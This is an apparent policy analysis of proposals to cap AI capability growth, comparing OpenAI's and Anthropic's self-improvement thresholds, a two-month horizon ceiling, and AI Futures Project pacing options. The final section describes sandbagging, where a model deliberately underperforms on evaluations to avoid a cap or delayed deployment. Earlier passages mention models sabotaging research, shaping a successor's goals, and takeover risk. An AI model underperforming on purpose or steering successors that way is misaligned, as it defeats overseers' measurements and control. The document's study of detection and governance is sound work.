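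Under a cap with a fixed interval, developers would then wait as long for a small improvement in ability as they once did for a large one. That may be too strict, or it may be right if the small improvement lets models run a laboratory by themselves. We can't tell which from how long tasks take humans, so a regulator would have to test for the dangerous abilities directly and lower the permitted ratio when models came close to having them.

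## Limits on capability growth proposed in 2026

None of the main limits under discussion by December 2026 restricts the ratio between two models' horizons. OpenAI and Anthropic have thresholds for how much AI may speed up AI research before the company must respond. A forum post proposes a halt once the 50% horizon reaches two months. This proposal comes closest to a horizon cap because it uses METR's measure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would limit companies' computing power, the models they use for research, or the risk they create.

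### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. At the High level, a model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would have in 2024, and OpenAI must tighten its security. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist. It is also Critical if it causes a "generational model improvement", such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), and sustains that pace for several months.

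*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that nobody could measure whether the red line had been crossed. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to recognize equivalent progress, or specify how many months "several months" means. The post argues that if OpenAI means METR's time horizons would have to double five times as fast, OpenAI should commit to that.

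Even that commitment would need a baseline. The estimates of how fast horizons used to grow differ enough to change the result:

| Old pace | Doubling time | Latest pace (3.6 months) compared with it | Doubling time at twice the old pace | At five times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 1.9 times as fast | 104 days | 41 days |
| 2024, ryan_greenblatt's estimate | 185 days | 1.7 times | 93 days | 37 days |
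| 2024, models of that year alone | 143 days | 1.3 times | 72 days | 29 days |

*What twofold and fivefold acceleration would mean for horizons.*

OpenAI's own example is far more permissive than any of these. The horizon rose 3.2-fold, from 38 minutes for o1 to 121 minutes for o3, and repeating that step every four weeks would double the horizon every 17 days. If "several months" means six, then under the 185-day baseline the horizon could grow 30-fold before the threshold took effect. With an o1-to-o3 step every four weeks, it could grow about 1,900-fold.

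The post also argues that the threshold comes too late. Six months at five times the old pace is 30 months of ordinary progress, which the post rounds up to about three years. According to the post, a company moving five times as fast would soon be moving ten or twenty times as fast.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully. A company might reasonably want such a clause in a voluntary policy, but the clause lets the least careful developer loosen everyone's limit.

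### Anthropic's twofold threshold

The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is lower. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the July 2026 version sets two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the speed-up plausibly comes from AI doing research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

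Anthropic has had trouble defining this too. An earlier version used effective compute, which combines computing power with efficiency gains. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024, so two years of progress in one would be roughly a thousandfold increase. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, but readers couldn't tell whether that meant doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) specified that it meant AI progress and called the change minor.

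Cotra's arithmetic suggests that the two readings are far apart. Capabilities improve through more computing power and better methods. If each contributed half of the old pace and computing power kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Better methods require experiments as well as labor, so labor would have to speed up even more, by a factor of perhaps four to nine. Cotra thinks the required speedup in labor may now be around ten, because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Researchers' productivity would therefore have passed a threshold of twice its old level long before progress doubled.

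The threshold was first seriously tested in the second half of 2026. In a public document that August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

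METR's overall estimate of about two also depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Borderline cases are therefore a problem for a threshold on acceleration, as they are for a horizon cap. The threshold also compares rates of progress on an index, and a doubled rate means little unless each point on the index represents the same amount of progress.

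On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share offering prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected progress. This gives the policy an advantage over a horizon cap, which can't apply until there is a model to test.

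Anthropic's response to crossing a threshold has also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has relied on published safety goals and risk reports. Anthropic says it can still pause whenever it considers that appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it.

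### A more measurable version

Forethought had suggested a more exact test in March 2025. It considers AI dangerous if the AI triples the pace of software progress, meaning everything that improves models apart from more computing power. The warning sign is a doubling of that pace. For example, if a company normally needed half as much computing power each year to train an equally good model, the requirement would fall eightfold in three years. The warning sign would be the same fall within 18 months, provided the speed-up was plausibly due to AI. The company would check every two months and pause if it saw the sign, unless it already had strong protective measures. Forethought based the test on three years' worth of progress so that one lucky stretch wouldn't trigger a pause.

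This test can be expressed in terms of time horizons. If the old pace was a doubling every seven months, three years of progress is about a 35-fold increase. The longest horizon was two hours in April 2025, set by o3, and press reports put it at roughly 40 hours in November 2026. That is about a 20-fold increase in 19 months, so the warning wouldn't have appeared yet, provided the change of task suite didn't distort the comparison much.

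Showing that AI caused a speed-up is harder than showing that there was one. Forethought recommends randomized trials and staff surveys. But in May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are poor at estimating such effects. METR now tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance, but Anthropic redacted the reasons.

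A horizon cap applies to capability growth whatever its cause, even if the growth is steady. A company whose models improve at 1.9 times the old pace never crosses a twofold acceleration threshold, even though its horizon may grow tenfold a year. Acceleration thresholds suit a regulator who mainly fears a runaway process in which AI improves AI, but they come too late for one who thinks the present pace is already too fast.

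### A ceiling of two months

The post that criticizes OpenAI's threshold proposes instead that developers halt when the 50% horizon reaches two months, as measured by an independent body. A good researcher needs about two months to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, will accept. The author admits that the number is somewhat arbitrary and may be too permissive, but cares more about having a concrete commitment in advance.

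Assuming one doubling every 3.5 months, the author expected the line to be roughly two years away. This estimate seems to mistakenly count every hour of the day and night, which makes two months about 1,460 hours. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, so two months is about 330 hours.

| Best horizon at the start | Doubling time | Time to 330 working hours | Time to 1,460 calendar hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
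| 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3.5 months | 17 months | 24 months |
| 16 hours (lowest estimate for Claude Mythos Preview) | 3.5 months | 15 months | 23 months |
| 40 hours (reported for late 2026) | 3.6 months | 11 months | 19 months |

*Time until the 50% horizon reaches two months.*

The estimate of two years holds only if task length is counted in calendar hours. In METR's unit, about three doublings remained in late 2026, and the best model would reach the ceiling around November 2027. A cap of one doubling every seven months would delay that by about ten months.

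A ceiling needs no reference model, so the regulator doesn't have to keep an old model available and developers can't benefit from manipulating one. But errors that affect all models equally no longer cancel. If the human times are wrong by a factor of 2.3, which is possible according to ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a measured 330 hours could be anywhere from about 145 to 760. At the latest pace, that moves the date when models reach the ceiling by more than four months in either direction. A new task suite could also move the date. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR changed its suite in January, equivalent to more than two months of growth at that pace.

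A ceiling also doesn't limit the size of increases below it. A developer could go from 40 hours to 320 in one release, leaving testers with a model whose horizon is eight times that of any they had studied. A doubling cap would prevent this jump but would eventually let developers pass 330 hours. The two rules address different dangers and could be combined, so that the cap limits each increase and developers need permission to pass the ceiling.

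A model at the ceiling probably couldn't write the NeurIPS paper, since models have done much worse on METR's tests of research judgment than on coding. The ceiling might therefore stop models before they could do what the author fears. But it could also come too late, if models that can't write a paper by themselves already do most of the work on one.

One reader of the post argued for stopping immediately, because each new model shortens the path to superintelligence and makes a pause harder. The author replied that an immediate stop would be ideal but that a future limit is politically easier to accept.

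### The AI Futures Project's options

In August 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four tentative proposals for pacing development.

The simplest proposed limit is a temporary pause on improving models, including those that companies use only internally. A regulator could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Companies could still produce training data for later and make existing models cheaper to run, but they couldn't train new ones.

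The next option is to divide the computing power: at least 70% might go to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would have trouble telling safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that secretly used that share to improve its models would be paying for work that its competitors got for free. The government would track capabilities with a measure such as Epoch AI's index, preferably with some private tests, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

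Under a third option, companies could use a model to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group recommends either this option or the division of computing power.

If horizons double every 3.6 months, they double 2.5 times in nine months, so under the nine-month rule the newest model's horizon would be about 5.7 times (2^2.5) that of the best model researchers could use. If the newest model had a horizon of 40 hours, researchers could use one with a horizon of about seven hours. Recent releases suggest a smaller ratio. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, nine months before the reports of 40 hours, a ratio of 3.3, though the two figures come from different task suites. At the same doubling rate, the wait of 60 to 90 days that Anthropic's chief executive favors corresponds to a ratio of 1.5 to 1.8, and the company's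 present wait of 14 days to a ratio of 1.1.

This ratio describes how far research tools lag behind the newest product. It doesn't cap the next model, which could still be many times better than the last. The gap depends on the pace of progress: the ratio would be 2.4 if horizons doubled every seven months, and 23 if they doubled every two months. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because the rule has most effect when AI is improving fastest. People who don't expect AI to speed up its own development should find the rule easier to accept, since they would expect it to be a small burden. The rule would also give the public access to models before companies used them for research, and delay the time when a model could sabotage that research or train its successor to share its goals.

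The last option limits risk directly. Several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe in the coming period. The government would average the estimates for each company and require that average to stay below a maximum.

### Why the group prefers to limit risk

The AI Futures Project thinks this last option, a limit on risk, would be best if a government could carry it out well. The pace of progress is only a rough measure of danger. A company that finds a model trying to influence its successor's goals should withdraw it and fix the problem, but under a speed limit the company gets no credit for doing so. Under a limit on risk, it would get credit for that and for expensive precautions, such as using a less efficient design that people can monitor. It could also progress faster when there is good evidence that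 doing so is safe.

The group also says that a fixed share of computing power slows progress at the wrong time. Most of the extra time comes while models are relatively weak, but it would be worth more later, when the danger is greater and the models could help with safety research. This objection applies less to a horizon cap with a fixed interval. The cap requires the same wait for every doubling, however fast progress would otherwise be, so it causes longer delays as AI research speeds up. It shares the other weakness, because careful and reckless developers would face the same limit.

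The proposal's numbers show how rough a risk limit would be. The group supposes, for illustration, a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if AI development continues at full speed, which regulation could reduce to around 40%. With three companies, it suggests an average limit of about 1% per company per month. At that rate, the combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

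Nobody can measure a 1% monthly risk of takeover the way METR measures success on tasks. Assessors would rely on judgment, companies would press them for lower estimates, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. The group concedes all this and notes that a computing limit treats every company alike. A horizon cap would also be hard to apply selectively if the law set the task suite and statistical methods in advance. The cap could reasonably serve as a fallback for governments that can't yet establish competent risk assessors.

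A limit that binds only US companies would also be short-lived. The group estimates that China is four to eight months behind the US and would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. If Chinese horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months while a cap held US horizons to one doubling every seven months, China would catch up in 8 to 16 months, or later if its progress slowed along with America's.

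### Predicting a horizon from computing power

Developers learn a model's horizon only after training it, so the cap would be more practical if they could predict the horizon from the computing power they planned to use. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that they can.

Their model has two parts. The horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E, and ideas may get harder to find as A rises:

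Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) · E^λ

After a while, A grows at λ/b times the rate at which E grows. If the horizon is a power of A · C with exponent γ, and both kinds of compute grow together, then

growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/b) · growth rate of compute.

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. At OpenAI, compute and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. On that basis, the earlier proposal to hold growth in computing power to 58% a year would slow the horizon's growth to one doubling every 18 months.

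To check the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in a family use essentially the same algorithms, so differences in horizon should come from compute. A fit with one slope for all 30 data points, and a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, explained 90.6% of the variation. The figure rose to 94.9% when they adjusted for how well each model's training used its compute. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

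That is a good fit for a long-term forecast but a poor one for a doubling cap. If horizons were spread evenly over eight doublings, each prediction would typically be off by a factor of 1.6, or 1.4 with the adjustment. To have a 95% chance of staying under a ratio of 2, a developer would have to aim for a ratio of about 0.9, or 1.1 with the adjustment, which means planning for little or no improvement. These figures apply to models with known algorithms. A new training method adds an error that the comparison within families can't show.

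The developer could instead test the model several times during training and stop when it came close to the limit. OpenAI's framework already calls for evaluations during development. But each full measurement takes a week or two, so the tests during training would have to be shorter and less exact.

Whitfill and colleagues also used their model to forecast the effect of slower compute growth. OpenAI projected that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. On that projection, the 50% horizon would reach one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon would reach it seven years later than on the old trend. The delays are longer for more demanding milestones because more of the progress towards them would come after the slowdown begins.

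Progress has been faster than the projected dates implied. A one-month horizon is only about two doublings from 40 hours, and at the most recent pace models would reach it in mid-2027. The model's main assumption, that compute is the only bottleneck in research, also looks weaker. It rules out a rapid acceleration through AI labor alone, but METR's investigators are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic. If AI labor now drives much of the progress, a limit on compute will restrain horizons less than the formula implies, and predictions based on compute will tend to be too low.

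The formula helps explain why limiting research to a fixed share of compute becomes less effective over time. Suppose a company has to cut its research compute from 60% of the total to 5%, a factor of 12. If its total compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, its research compute returns to its old level after about two years and then grows as fast as before. The rule causes one long delay, after which horizons grow at their former rate unless the regulator reduces the share again.

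### Models inside the company

A cap that covered only released models would miss much of the capability growth it is meant to control. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration is clear when internal models are included, and adding the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

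OpenAI's Critical threshold applies during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model, while many of the safeguards at its High level apply only before release. The AI Futures Project would let auditors see evaluations of every internal model. A horizon cap also needs to cover internal models, but developers save many versions of a model during training and METR couldn't measure them all. The rule could require a measurement before a model does research inside the company or serves customers. A developer could then finish training a model that exceeded the limit, but couldn't use it to build the next one.

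Most current thresholds leave the decision to the company. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Outside organizations tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks, hacking and deliberate underperformance, but not for self-improvement, the only tracked category without outside testing, according to the post on OpenAI's red line.

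Anthropic gave METR much more access. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could remove any confidential information from METR's account, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the removed information. Anthropic said it was withholding details that might help other developers move faster. That's a fair concern for a rule meant to slow development, but without those details, outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

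A horizon cap would require less disclosure. METR could publish both horizons, the curves and the pass rates by task length without revealing how the company trained either model. For access to unreleased models, the AI Futures Project suggests auditors who work inside the companies, interviews, and protection for whistleblowers, who could report a model the company had not declared.

### Deliberate underperformance

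Training a model to score low enough to pass a cap is a form of what researchers call sandbagging. A model might also do badly on purpose if it expected a high score to delay its deployment. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the abilities it is still studying, and plans either to find tests that overcome it or to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch a company that had trained its model to fail at certain tasks. They could train the model further on those tasks, since a model that already has an ability should recover it quickly. AI systems could also search the company's research records for signs of the earlier training. Neither check is certain to work, and the second depends on complete records.

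Extra training complicates a limit set as a ratio between the horizons of a new model and a reference model. The training may teach the new model something as well as reveal hidden abilities, and either effect lengthens its horizon. If auditors gave only the new model extra training, they could push an honest developer over the limit. They would have to give the reference model the same training and compare the two results. This roughly doubles the work, but it also removes the advantage a developer gets from tuning the reference model to score well.
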